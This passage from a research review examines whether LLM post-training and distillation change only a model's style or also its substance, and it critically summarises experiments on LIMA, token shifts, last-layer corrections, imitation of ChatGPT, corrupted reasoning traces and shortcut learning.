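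The result showed that a good chat model needed far less post-training data than developers were using. It did not show that only style had changed, because a small number of examples limits how much a model can learn but can still teach it more than style. Thirteen of the examples taught the model to reject harmful requests fully or in part, which affects what it does as well as how it writes. The prompts were also mostly open-ended, so a rater might prefer an answer for its tone as easily as for its content. None of the five models in the comparison was LLaMA 65B before fine-tuning, so the study did not measure how much the fine-tuning had changed.

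### Comparing models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured how post-training changes a model's choice of tokens. They had a post-trained model answer a question, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the post-trained model had chosen. They called a position unshifted if the base model ranked that token first, marginal if it ranked it second or third, and shifted if it ranked it lower.

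For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, 77.7 percent of tokens were unshifted and 92.2 percent were in the base model's top three. Two other pairs of models gave similar results. The shifted tokens were mostly polite openings, connectives, list markers and safety phrases, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". In an answer about Chihuahuas, the breed's name and most of the facts about its size were unshifted. The two models differed most at the start of an answer, where Zhang and Wu also found the largest shifts in style.

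Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour without any training. They wrote a 1,011-token prompt with general instructions and three sample answers in an assistant's style. Other models scored the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as clarity, factuality and safety. Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with the prompt, compared with 4.44 for its fine-tuned version. Llama 2 7B averaged 4.33 with the prompt, compared with 4.47 for its chat version. The researchers cautioned that coding, mathematics and agent tasks may still require training.

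The token comparison favors the base model because it always continues text that the post-trained model wrote. Once an answer has begun "To find the total cost, we need to", the base model only has to continue it, but it might never have started that way itself. Small differences also add up. If the models agreed on each token independently with probability 0.777, they would agree on 20 tokens in a row only about 0.6 percent of the time.

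Counting tokens also gives each one equal weight, regardless of how much it affects the rest of the reply. If a user asks how to embezzle money, the single token "sorry" at the start of the reply may determine whether the model refuses or explains how to fake expense reports.

A few tokens can greatly affect a reasoning model's accuracy. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RL on mathematics. RL left the next-token probabilities almost unchanged at more than 98 percent of positions in one version and more than 83 percent in the other. The team then had the base model solve problems from AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, but replaced its tokens with an RL model's at some of the positions where the two differed most. With tokens from the less altered RL model, replacing fewer than 4 percent,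 about 38 per solution, raised accuracy from 8 percent to over 25 percent, which matched that RL model. With tokens from the more altered one, replacing 7.8 percent raised accuracy to over 44 percent. Replacing a similarly small share of the RL models' tokens with the base model's erased their gains.

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in four pairs of base and RL-trained models. RL changed the top choice of token at only 1 to 4 percent of positions, and the new choice was nearly always among the base model's top five. When they replaced the base model's tokens at those positions with the RL model's, the base model matched the RL model's accuracy exactly. The design almost guarantees this, because a model that takes the RL model's choice wherever the two disagree will write the RL model's solution. The Qwen team's test is more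 informative because it limited the number of replacements and then let the base model finish alone. In that test, even the first few replacements improved accuracy.

These results support the claim that the ability comes from pretraining, since RL mostly promoted tokens that were already likely under the base model. But the changes affected whether the answers were correct, so they were not only changes of style, even though few tokens changed. Readers can't reliably tell style from substance by looking at the changed words, because many were common words such as "the", and the base model's alternatives often looked just as reasonable but led to worse solutions. The pattern may also be specific to RL, because SFT on the same base model changed many more positions.

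### Scores that keep rising

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tests with objectively correct answers instead of relying on raters' preferences. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require several steps. Scores approximately followed a power law:

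P ∝ D^(1/b)

Here P is the score, D is the number of examples, and b depends on the model and the task. If b were 4, doubling the score would take 16 times as many examples. The law can hold only over a limited range, since no score can exceed 100 percent. But the models were still improving well beyond LIMA's 1,000 examples.

The researchers also had GPT-4o classify the mistakes in the models' wrong answers. Formatting mistakes levelled off after about 100 examples, while mistakes in reasoning and arithmetic kept decreasing up to the full set of 7,500 math problems.

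In another test, they trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 percent of the test problems and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5 percent. Yet GPT-4o, judging with the LIMA study's instructions, preferred the LIMA copy's answers in 84.4 percent of comparisons and the GSM8K copy's in 0.24 percent. A judge can evidently prefer answers in a chat assistant's style even when the mathematics is wrong, which weakens any conclusion drawn from preferences alone. Training on 1,000 examples can also change a skill considerably, so LIMA's small training set could have changed more than style.

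Raghavendra and colleagues also argue that post-training helps models absorb facts from after their pretraining data ended. They wrote 100 items about recent events and taught them to the base version of Llama 3 8B and to a version already fine-tuned to answer questions in several steps. On questions that required a further step of reasoning, the base model rose from 12 to 37 percent and the fine-tuned model from 27 to 55 percent, so the two gained about the same amount. The evidence is stronger for using facts than for storing them. When the researchers put the relevant fact in the prompt instead, the fine-tuned model gained 44 points and the base model 22.

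The rising scores show that post-training changes more than style, but not where the skills came from. More examples could teach a model a new method, or make it more reliable at using one it already knows. Lambert favours the second explanation in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, arguing that post-training mostly extracts and amplifies behaviour already latent in the base model. He points out that RL on a few thousand mathematics prompts can achieve more than SFT on millions of examples.

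Lambert still rejects the word "superficial" because the gains are large. His team raised one model's average score from 35 to 48 without redoing most of its pretraining. He therefore agrees with much of what the hypothesis says about where a model's knowledge comes from, but disagrees about how much post-training changes the model. He also counts mid-training as part of post-training, so he attributes more of a model's knowledge to post-training than he would under a narrower definition.

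### What the last layer can learn

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin et al., 2025) tries to measure how much of post-training is superficial. It defines superficial knowledge as what a model can acquire by restyling its tokens, without changing how the model captures the relationships between them.

Their method uses the structure of the network. At each position, a model's layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, h. A final matrix, W, then converts h into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

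scores = Wh

Chen and colleagues froze all the layers of a base model and added a trainable correction, ΔW, to the final matrix:

scores = (W + ΔW)h

ΔW is a correction trained to bring the base model's token probabilities as close as possible to the post-trained model's. It can change which token the model picks in a given internal state, but not how the model computes that state from the text. For instance, it might learn to make the model begin with "To find" where the base model would have written a heading.

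The superficial share of post-training is then the part of the total gain that the correction recovers. On GSM8K, LLaMA 2 7B scored 3.7 percent as a base model, 14.0 percent with the correction and 23.0 percent as a chat model. The correction therefore recovered 10.3 of 19.3 points, or 53 percent. The same calculation gives these shares for all four models that Chen and colleagues tested:

| Model | Avoiding toxic text | Avoiding harmful answers | Truthfulness | Mathematics |
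|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 94% | 53% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 100% | 100% | 67% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 93% | 74% | 25% |
| Qwen 3B | 100% | 100% | 74% | 38% |

For the two LLaMA models together, Chen and colleagues report 78 percent for truthfulness and 58 percent for mathematics.

One question asked for the total cost of 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the correction, it set out the steps as the chat model did and correctly calculated $204, $160 and $330, but gave their sum as $894 instead of $694. Writing out each step gave the model intermediate results to work from, so a change of style can improve reasoning even when the layers that do the reasoning stay fixed.

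The shares for safety mean that a change to the last layer was enough to produce the safe answers. They do not mean that refusing harmful requests is merely style, since whether a model helps someone do harm is part of its substance. One explanation is that the base model already represented what makes a request harmful, and the correction linked this to a refusal. But the safety test contained only harmful questions, so a model that refused everything would also have received a perfect score.

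Training on chat examples alone did not have this effect. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on the LIMA examples, the model learned to answer like an assistant but not to refuse harmful requests. The share of its answers that received the worst possible harm rating rose from 66 to 84 percent.

### The shortest program

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure information instead of examples or layers. They define the complexity of a task T at a performance level δ as the length, in bits, of the shortest program P that scores at least δ:

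C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

They then define a second complexity for programs that can use a model's weights, θ, without counting those weights towards their length:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P using θ) ≥ δ }

Under this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that for many useful tasks the first number is large and the second is small, which would mean the pretrained model already contains almost everything needed for those tasks.

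Without a model, a program that solves grade-school word problems with 70 percent accuracy would have to contain everything needed to read English, plan the steps and calculate the answer. A program that can use a base model needs to contain only what the model lacks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built such programs in three ways. Some contained a compressed prompt, some contained compressed training examples and code to fine-tune the model on them, and others contained the weights of a small adapter. A program's length included its own code and data, but not standard software libraries.

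Before adaptation, the tested base models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the accuracy of Olmo3-32B to 72.2 percent. Well over half of that program must have been ordinary code, because the script alone took 2,832 bits if it used fine-tuning and 3,704 if it used prompting. A program of 151 kilobytes reached 78.4 percent. In translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised the score of Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard measure of similarity to human translations.

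Reaching the best possible score could take a much larger program. The accuracy of SmolLM3, a base model with 3 billion parameters, stopped improving only when the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of a complete new set of weights, so reaching that accuracy took more than a superficial change. For the post-trained version, lengthening the program beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference. Its best accuracy was 82.8 percent, compared with 58.4 percent for the base model.

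Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it easy to access. Their measurements fit this account, but a model that learned new mathematics during post-training would also need only a short program afterwards. They acknowledge that the model's post-training data included the GSM8K training problems, which could explain part of the effect. The program lengths are upper limits, since nobody can prove that no shorter program exists. Complexity is even harder to estimate without a pretrained model, so the claim that these tasks are complex to begin with is plausible but not demonstrated.

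### Different meanings of "superficial"

Some of the disagreement is about what "superficial" means. Raghavendra and colleagues take it to imply that a few examples should bring a model close to its best score, and find this false for mathematics. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a task can need little information for a good score and much more for an excellent one. They also tested Chen and colleagues' method on Olmo3-7B and found that training only the last layer gave long programs with low accuracy. Much of the improvement in mathematics is therefore superficial by the program-length definition, since a short program can produce it, but "deep" by Chen and colleagues' definition, since training the last layer alone cannot.

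Researchers call post-training superficial in four senses: it uses few examples, changes few parameters, adds little information, or changes only style. None of these implies the others. LIMA used few examples but adjusted all of the model's parameters. Chen and colleagues changed only one matrix, but in LLaMA 2 7B that matrix has about 131 million entries, far more information than a short prompt. Akgül and colleagues captured the RL models' gains in mathematics with adapters containing less than half a percent of the parameters, so changing few parameters can improve a skill.

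A small amount of information can also change substance. A prompt telling a model to comply with every request is a few words long, but it could change whether the model helps a criminal. Conversely, teaching a model to write in an invented dialect with 10,000 new words would take many examples and a lot of information, even if all its claims stayed the same. So evidence that post-training is small in one of the first three senses cannot show that it only changes style.

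Chen and colleagues' definition also depends on where in the network a change occurs, and Laubrock found that post-training can change layers well below the last one. In two models with checkpoints for each training stage, he combined the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another. The change in how the models judged whether a text was human or AI-written came from weights in the early layers. He then copied internal states between checkpoints. From the middle layers onward, this transferred the change when the states came from positions after the text, such as the question, but not when they came from the text itself. Post-training had mostly changed how the models turned what they represented into an answer.

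Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments about news articles to a set of fine-tuning data. This changed little in what probes could detect in the model's representation of the texts, but the model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages. On chat messages, the same training reversed the model's judgments, and it tended to rate human messages as more likely to be AI-written than messages an AI had produced.

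## Models trained to imitate stronger models

Distillation trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Those outputs contain both style and substance, so tests of the student can show which it learned. Researchers can also damage the content of the outputs before training, then measure how much the student still improves.

### Copies of ChatGPT

By 2023, several groups had fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers, for example, claimed that it reached 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had posted online.

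About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70 percent of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Adding more imitation data soon stopped improving the ratings.

Imitation training, however, did not raise scores on tests with correct answers. On Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, LLaMA 13B fell from 20 to 15 percent after the training, and the 7B model fell from 17 to 10 percent. ChatGPT scored 31 percent. Adding more imitation data did not improve scores on general knowledge or coding either.

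The style of the answers, meanwhile, moved steadily closer to ChatGPT's:

| Measure of style | LLaMA before training | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | Another ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
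| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The last column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, which gives a rough upper limit for imitation. Tone reached that limit within 20 million tokens, while the use of lists was still improving at 150 million, so some features of style took more data to learn than others. Over this range of data, the models learned the style but did not gain the knowledge, even at the upper end.

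The fall in factual scores may overstate the loss of knowledge. Answers on Natural Questions count as correct only if they match exactly, so a chatty sentence containing the right name could be marked wrong. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational training data conflicts with this kind of test. The result also depended on what the models were trained to imitate. When the researchers trained LLaMA 13B on ChatGPT's answers to about 6,000 short factual questions, its score rose from 20 to 27 percent, closing nearly two thirds of the gap with ChatGPT. Some of that gain could come from learning to answer briefly.

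As imitation data increased, the models also produced less toxic text and declined questionable requests much as ChatGPT did. Gudibande and colleagues describe this as inheriting ChatGPT's safety "style", although these changes are not purely stylistic.

### Why the raters were misled

One test question was how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning method. ChatGPT and the best imitation model both wrote an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, while the imitation model's was wrong throughout. For example, it described REINFORCE as using a separate critic for each action, although standard REINFORCE has no critic. Someone who had never studied the subject would have little reason to prefer either answer.

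The crowd workers were not experts, and their task was to judge overall quality, not to check facts. The researchers had removed coding prompts because crowd workers could not review them reliably. Grading with GPT-4 did not solve the problem, since its ratings followed the same trends. The raters were still partly right, because the original models often failed to follow instructions and an answer that stayed on topic was a real improvement.

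*Judging the Judges* (2026) isolated the effect of style by giving five model graders pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four graders chose the formatted answer 73 to 97 percent of the time, compared with an average of 57 percent for two human annotators. The human sample is too small to show whether people have any preference, but the gap suggests that formatting influences many model graders more than it influences people.

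If researchers track training with a grader like this, style will seem to improve early and strongly, even when the content has not changed.

### Damaging the reasoning but keeping its form

Reasoning models answer only after writing a long trace in which they try an approach, check it and sometimes go back. Researchers can put mathematical errors into a trace without changing much about how it looks, which makes traces useful for separating style from substance.

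In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was already an assistant, on 17,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. This raised Qwen's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 16.7 to 56.7 percent. Low-rank fine-tuning worked about as well as training all the parameters. In Zhang and Wu's experiments, low rank limited how well models learned facts but not style, so this result suggests that Qwen did not need to learn much new knowledge.

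The researchers then ran a separate experiment with 4,618 correct traces from another teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview. They damaged the traces in various ways and trained a new student on each version. For the wrong-answer version, they instead used an equal number of traces that ended in a wrong answer. The scores below are averages over four mathematics tests.

| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
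| None (the student before training) | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Sentences containing words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the written-up solution | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

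The student scored 3.2 points lower after training on wrong answers than after training on correct ones. That difference is small compared with the total score, but it is a third of the 9.6 points that correct traces added. It is also uncertain, because 2.5 of the 3.2 points come from AIME, which has only 30 problems. The student solved 9 of them after training on wrong answers and 12 after training on correct ones.

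Shuffling the steps erased the gain, but the students still sounded like reasoning models. They wrote longer answers than the student trained on correct traces and used words such as "wait" more often. Over 92 percent of their answers began with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", when there was nothing to reconsider. Removing the sentences with those words from the training data left about two thirds of the gain. A student can therefore pick up the typical phrases of reasoning without the skill, and can learn much of the skill from traces that lack those phrases.

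The preprint's subtitle was "Structure, not content, is what matters!" The student trained on entirely random digits is a clear counterexample to that claim, since it could solve almost nothing. The published version, *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), has no subtitle and calls structure critical without dismissing content.

### A wrong answer does not make a trace worthless

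Students may learn from wrong-answer traces because most of the reasoning in them is right. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) examined ten traces with wrong answers and ten with correct answers, all from Gemma-2-27B-IT. Six of the wrong-answer traces had only minor problems, while four of the correct-answer traces were fundamentally flawed. In one of these four, the model had to count the ways to choose four courses from a list. It counted some combinations more than once and still reached the correct total of 9 by luck.

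Chandra and colleagues trained students on these traces and on solutions written by people. Trained on 594 grade-school problems, Gemma-2-2B scored 29 percent with human solutions, 38 percent with the teacher's correct traces and 40 percent with its wrong ones. The researchers attribute much of this to the teacher's writing being closer to what the student would have written. On a harder set of competition problems, the student's loss at the start of training was 0.86 on human solutions and about 0.57 on the teacher's traces.

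To test this explanation, they had the teacher paraphrase the human solutions without adding any detail. A larger student, Gemma-2-9B, scored 30 percent on competition problems after training on the originals and 37 percent after training on the paraphrases. If the paraphrases did not change the mathematics, the style of the training text affected how much skill the student gained.

Familiar style could not make up for bad mathematics, however. Chandra and colleagues also had the teacher write completely flawed traces, with invented formulas and false lemmas. These traces were just as familiar, with a starting loss of 0.59. When they made up a quarter of the training data, Gemma-2-2B scored 18 percent on the competition problems, compared with 23 percent when all the traces had correct answers. When every trace was flawed, it scored 8 percent, below its 12 percent before training.

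Correctness also mattered more on Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines given numbers to reach an exact target. Three students scored 34 to 38 percent after training on correct traces, but 16 to 21 percent after training on wrong ones. One bad step usually ruins a Countdown solution, so a wrong trace probably contains less worth copying.

### Copying only the patterns

Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, tried to transfer reasoning patterns without using a reasoning model as the teacher. They studied 17,000 successful traces and found four recurring stages: framing the problem, exploring approaches, checking them and combining the results. Phrases such as "Wait" and "What if" marked the transitions. They prompted GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, to imitate these stages and phrases, and kept about 18,000 traces that reached the right answer. For comparison,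 they collected the same number of traces from DeepSeek-R1.

GPT-4o's imitation traces worked nearly as well as the R1 traces. Qwen2.5-32B scored 16.7 percent on AIME 2024 before training, 46.7 percent after training on the GPT-4o traces and 53.3 percent after training on the R1 traces. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 36.4 percent on MATH500, another set of competition problems, to 64.2 percent with the GPT-4o traces and 68.4 percent with the R1 traces.

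With the same prompt, GPT-4o solved only 5 of the AIME problems (16.7 percent), while its student, Qwen, solved 14. Qwen can hardly have copied all of that ability from GPT-4o. It probably had some of the ability already, and learned from the traces to work in a way that used it.

But GPT-4o's traces also contained correct mathematics, so this experiment did not transfer style alone. When Lippmann and Yang altered the traces to end in wrong answers, Qwen scored 26.7 percent on AIME, compared with 20.0 percent when it was trained on questions and answers with no traces. They acknowledge that the reasoning in the altered traces is still correct until the answer, and they do not claim that style alone improves reasoning. Their main comparisons also lack a student trained on GPT-4o's ordinary solutions to the same problems, which would show how much the copied patterns added.

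### Ten examples

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, fine-tuned student models on only ten examples, repeated 20 times. Their main student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, was a base model that had already trained on a lot of mathematics. Its average score on five tests rose from 37.8 percent to 64.0 percent after fine-tuning on ten correct, step-by-step solutions. Five different random sets of ten gave similar results.

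Damaged solutions also helped. The average was 62.6 percent with wrong answers, 52.4 percent with disordered steps and 51.6 percent with garbled text. But when the ten examples contained only final answers, the average fell to 8.3 percent, far below the model's starting average.

Ten examples are too few to teach much mathematics, and garbled ones teach even less, so most of this ability must have come from pretraining. Using up to 2,500 examples from each source of problems never beat the average score reached with ten from each. How well the method worked also depended on the student model. Ten examples raised DeepSeek-Math-7B's score only from 9.9 to 10.2 percent on a slightly larger set of tests. DeepSeek's own version of that model, which had fuller post-training, scored 37.8 percent.

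### Manner or method

Yang and colleagues conclude that student models mostly imitate the format of reasoning and do not acquire deeper reasoning ability. But the format may itself be a useful method that lets the student use abilities it already had. If so, a student that learns to write out its steps has learned more than style.

The results with answers alone support the second reading. Training a model to leave out written steps cut its average from 37.8 to 8.3 percent, which should not have happened if the steps were only stylistic. Written steps help a model calculate, as they did in Chen and colleagues' donut problem. Yang and colleagues use "format" to mean the whole step-by-step procedure, so their finding that format explains most of the improvement is compatible with the view that the procedure is a skill.

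Their student kept more than half of the gain when trained on disordered steps, which seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that theirs kept none. A likely explanation is that the students had different things to learn. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was a base model and could gain a lot just by writing out steps consistently. Li and colleagues' student was already an assistant that wrote out its steps, so its gain had to come from exploring, checking and revising, which make sense only in the right order. It also trained on thousands of shuffled traces instead of ten, so it had far more opportunity to learn the disorder.

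Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that distillation mainly makes students do reliably what they could already do occasionally, which fits Lambert's account of post-training as elicitation. Before distillation, they gave each student several attempts at each problem in a set of olympiad questions and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. With 2 to 16 attempts, the students did about as well as they did with one attempt after distillation. Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems even with eight attempts, and distillation improved it only slightly.

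That may not be true of all distillation. A survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describes evidence on both sides. Some studies found that SFT increased the number of problems a model could solve even when it had many attempts, and another found that models could combine simple skills from their training to solve more complex problems. But models trained only on the shortest correct solutions did not learn to backtrack, while models trained with RL did. A student may fail to learn part of a method because its examples never show that part.

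### Whether effort follows difficulty

A student could also copy the length of its teacher's reasoning without learning when a problem needs more thought. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested this with 14 models. For problems in arithmetic, logic and everyday causal reasoning, they compared the length of each model's reasoning with the time people took to answer. The correlation was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1. For six students distilled from it, the average correlation fell from 0.53 before distillation to 0.34 after.

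Comparing each student with the same model before distillation matters because R1 is much larger than any of the students, and a smaller model might follow human difficulty less closely even without distillation. The measurements still differ, since the researchers counted only the reasoning trace for the students but the whole answer for the models before distillation.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the student models learned the form of reasoning without its function. But distillation also raised the students' average accuracy from 85.7 to 90.0 percent, so they learned more than the form. Taking longest on the problems that people find hard is one sign of good reasoning, but a model can reason well without doing so.

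They also propose that students lengthen their output by a fixed factor of about 2.44, however hard the problem is. That factor comes from comparing tokens per correct answer across the six pairs of models, and it cannot describe individual problems. The correlations use the logarithm of length, so multiplying every length by 2.44 would add about 0.89 to every logarithm and leave the correlation with human response times at 0.53. Since that correlation fell, the students must have lengthened their reasoning more on some problems than on others, in a pattern that fits human difficulty less well.

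Li and colleagues' student model did adjust its answer length to large differences in difficulty. After distillation, it averaged 3,972 tokens per answer on MATH500 and 15,902 on the harder AIME problems. Its averages before distillation were 684 and 825, so its answer length became more sensitive to the difficulty of the test. Some of the long AIME answers may have been repetitive failed attempts. A student can also write more on harder tests without its answer lengths matching people's judgments of which individual problems are hard.

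### Finished students and the question of order

Most of these studies compare students only after training. They show that a student can learn a stronger model's style without its skill, but not which it learns first. For example, the student trained on shuffled steps learned only the style because its training data no longer showed a coherent method, so its failure is not evidence of what a student learns first from intact traces.

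A few studies have followed student models during training. *The Imitation Game* (2026) tracked a model's scores on several tests as it learned to reason from examples. The scores rose for about 800 steps and then levelled off or slipped. The paper attributes the early gains to learning the answer format and argues that RL is better at teaching reasoning. But its evidence for this is the shape of the accuracy curves, and a student that quickly learned a useful method could produce the same curves.

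*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), by contrast, found that three base models trained on mathematical traces for eight passes through the data first got worse at other kinds of tasks and then recovered. Earlier studies had concluded that this training transfers poorly to other subjects, perhaps partly because they stopped after one pass. The dip would make sense if the models copied long, unfamiliar traces before they could use them well, but accuracy alone cannot confirm this. Yu and colleagues also cite a study in which performance on unfamiliar tasks rose and then fell, possibly because it used different tasks.

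## Training data that fit both a surface rule and a deeper one

A student model whose scores rise may have copied a format or learned a method, because either can produce right answers to the same problems. The same ambiguity arises whenever two rules fit a training set equally well. To find out which rule a model learns, researchers train it on examples where both rules give the same answer, then test it on examples where the answers differ.

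In shortcut learning, a model relies on an easy cue that can fail outside the training data, such as the word "illegal" in harmful requests. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (Li, 2022) gives an example from tests that ask whether two sentences contradict each other. A model can do well on such a test by answering "contradiction" whenever it sees a negation word. It would then be wrong about "The shop is open" and "The shop isn't closed".

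### A sentence task with two solutions

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, built 20 tasks that pair a grammatical rule with a surface rule. In one, the model must answer yes if the main verb of a sentence is in its "-ing" form. In the training data, the word "the" appears in every sentence with the answer yes and in no others.

| Use | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" form? | Contains "the"? |
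|---|---|---|---|
| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | Yes | Yes |
| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | No | No |
| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | Yes | No |
| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | No | Yes |

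All four sentences contain a verb ending in "-ing", so the model must work out which verb is the main one to apply the grammatical rule, but it only has to look for "the" to apply the surface rule. Both rules always give the correct answer in training, but they give opposite answers in the test.

Warstadt and colleagues scored each model by the correlation between its test answers and the answers the grammatical rule gives. If half the correct answers are yes and the model answers yes half the time, this score equals 2 × accuracy − 1. A model that always follows the grammatical rule scores 1, and a model that always goes by whether the sentence contains "the" gets every test sentence wrong and scores −1.

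A model might also follow the surface rule because it cannot detect the main verb. The researchers therefore fine-tuned each model on every rule separately, using data that fitted only that rule. They excluded a model's results on any task where it failed to learn one of the two rules this way.

### Detecting grammar and relying on it

The researchers pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public version, which had trained on about 30 billion. Most of the models could learn most of the grammatical features from unambiguous data. The main exception was that models pretrained on less than 100 million words learned two of the four features poorly.

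But when the training data fit both rules, models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed the surface rule. Only the model pretrained on 30 billion words followed the grammatical rule with any regularity, and even it often followed the surface rule. The checkpoint study of RoBERTa had found that classifiers could detect sentence structure in the model's internal activations early in training. These results show that a model can represent a grammatical feature long before it relies on it to generalise.

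The preference for surface rules was easy to overturn in most models. The researchers replaced 0.1, 0.3 or 1 percent of the training examples with sentences that fitted only the grammatical rule. Models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to the grammatical rule at between 0.1 and 0.3 percent. Models pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3 and 1 percent, and those pretrained on 1 million never fully switched.

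The preference also varied with the surface feature. Most models ignored sentence length in favour of grammar, even without the clarifying examples, but they relied heavily on whether a sentence was in title case.

The datasets of 1 billion and 30 billion words differed in content as well as size, which weakens the comparison. The larger one included news and web pages, while the smaller ones contained only Wikipedia articles and books. Only one model was trained on the larger dataset. Both amounts are also small by current standards, since developers now pretrain models on trillions of tokens. A current model may readily prefer a rule about main verbs, but Warstadt and colleagues expected features that depend on knowledge of meaning and the world to require more data than the simple ones they tested.

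### Other training examples can decide

Which rule a model learns depends on more than the amount of text. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could produce this question by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front, which is a surface rule, or by moving the main clause's auxiliary, which is the grammatical rule.

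The two rules turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into different questions. The surface rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while the grammatical rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The training data for the question task contained no sentences like this.

The researchers kept the question task the same but varied a second task, copying statements unchanged. In some versions, the copied statements were centre-embedded, meaning that a clause such as "who doesn't sing" separated the subject from its verb. They trained 50 models on each version, using different random seeds, and every model answered the ambiguous questions perfectly. All 50 models trained without centre-embedded statements failed to learn the grammatical rule, while models whose copied statements were all centre-embedded strongly favoured it.

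Copying a statement never involves moving a verb, so the copied statements did not contradict the surface rule for questions. Qin and colleagues argue that the nearest words predict the verb poorly in a centre-embedded sentence, so a model predicts such sentences better if it tracks their structure. Once it does, the grammatical rule for questions may take little extra learning. So how simple a rule is for a model depends partly on what else the model has had to learn.

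With some mixtures of statements, models settled on either the grammatical rule or the surface rule, depending only on the random seed. Other models switched between the two during training, although their loss and accuracy on ambiguous questions stayed steady. Biderman and colleagues cite this study as a warning that a behaviour found in one model may not appear in another trained on slightly different data. The same caution applies to any claim about learning order that rests on one training run.

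How a model receives the examples may also matter. In-context learning puts the examples in the prompt and leaves the model's weights fixed. *Comparing the learning dynamics of in-context learning and fine-tuning in language models* (2026) finds that in-context learning preserves more information about the input than fine-tuning does, but depends more on tendencies from pretraining. Fine-tuning suppresses features irrelevant to the task, which may be why it generalises less well from a few examples. Suppressing features could be a problem when the data is ambiguous, because a model that learned to look for "the" might stop representing which verb is the main one.

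### Two values behind one taste in cheese

Examples of good behaviour can be ambiguous too, because the same answer can follow from different values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to influence which value a model learns by adding a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In this stage, the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss its Model Spec (a document describing how its developer wants it to behave) and the reasons behind the spec.

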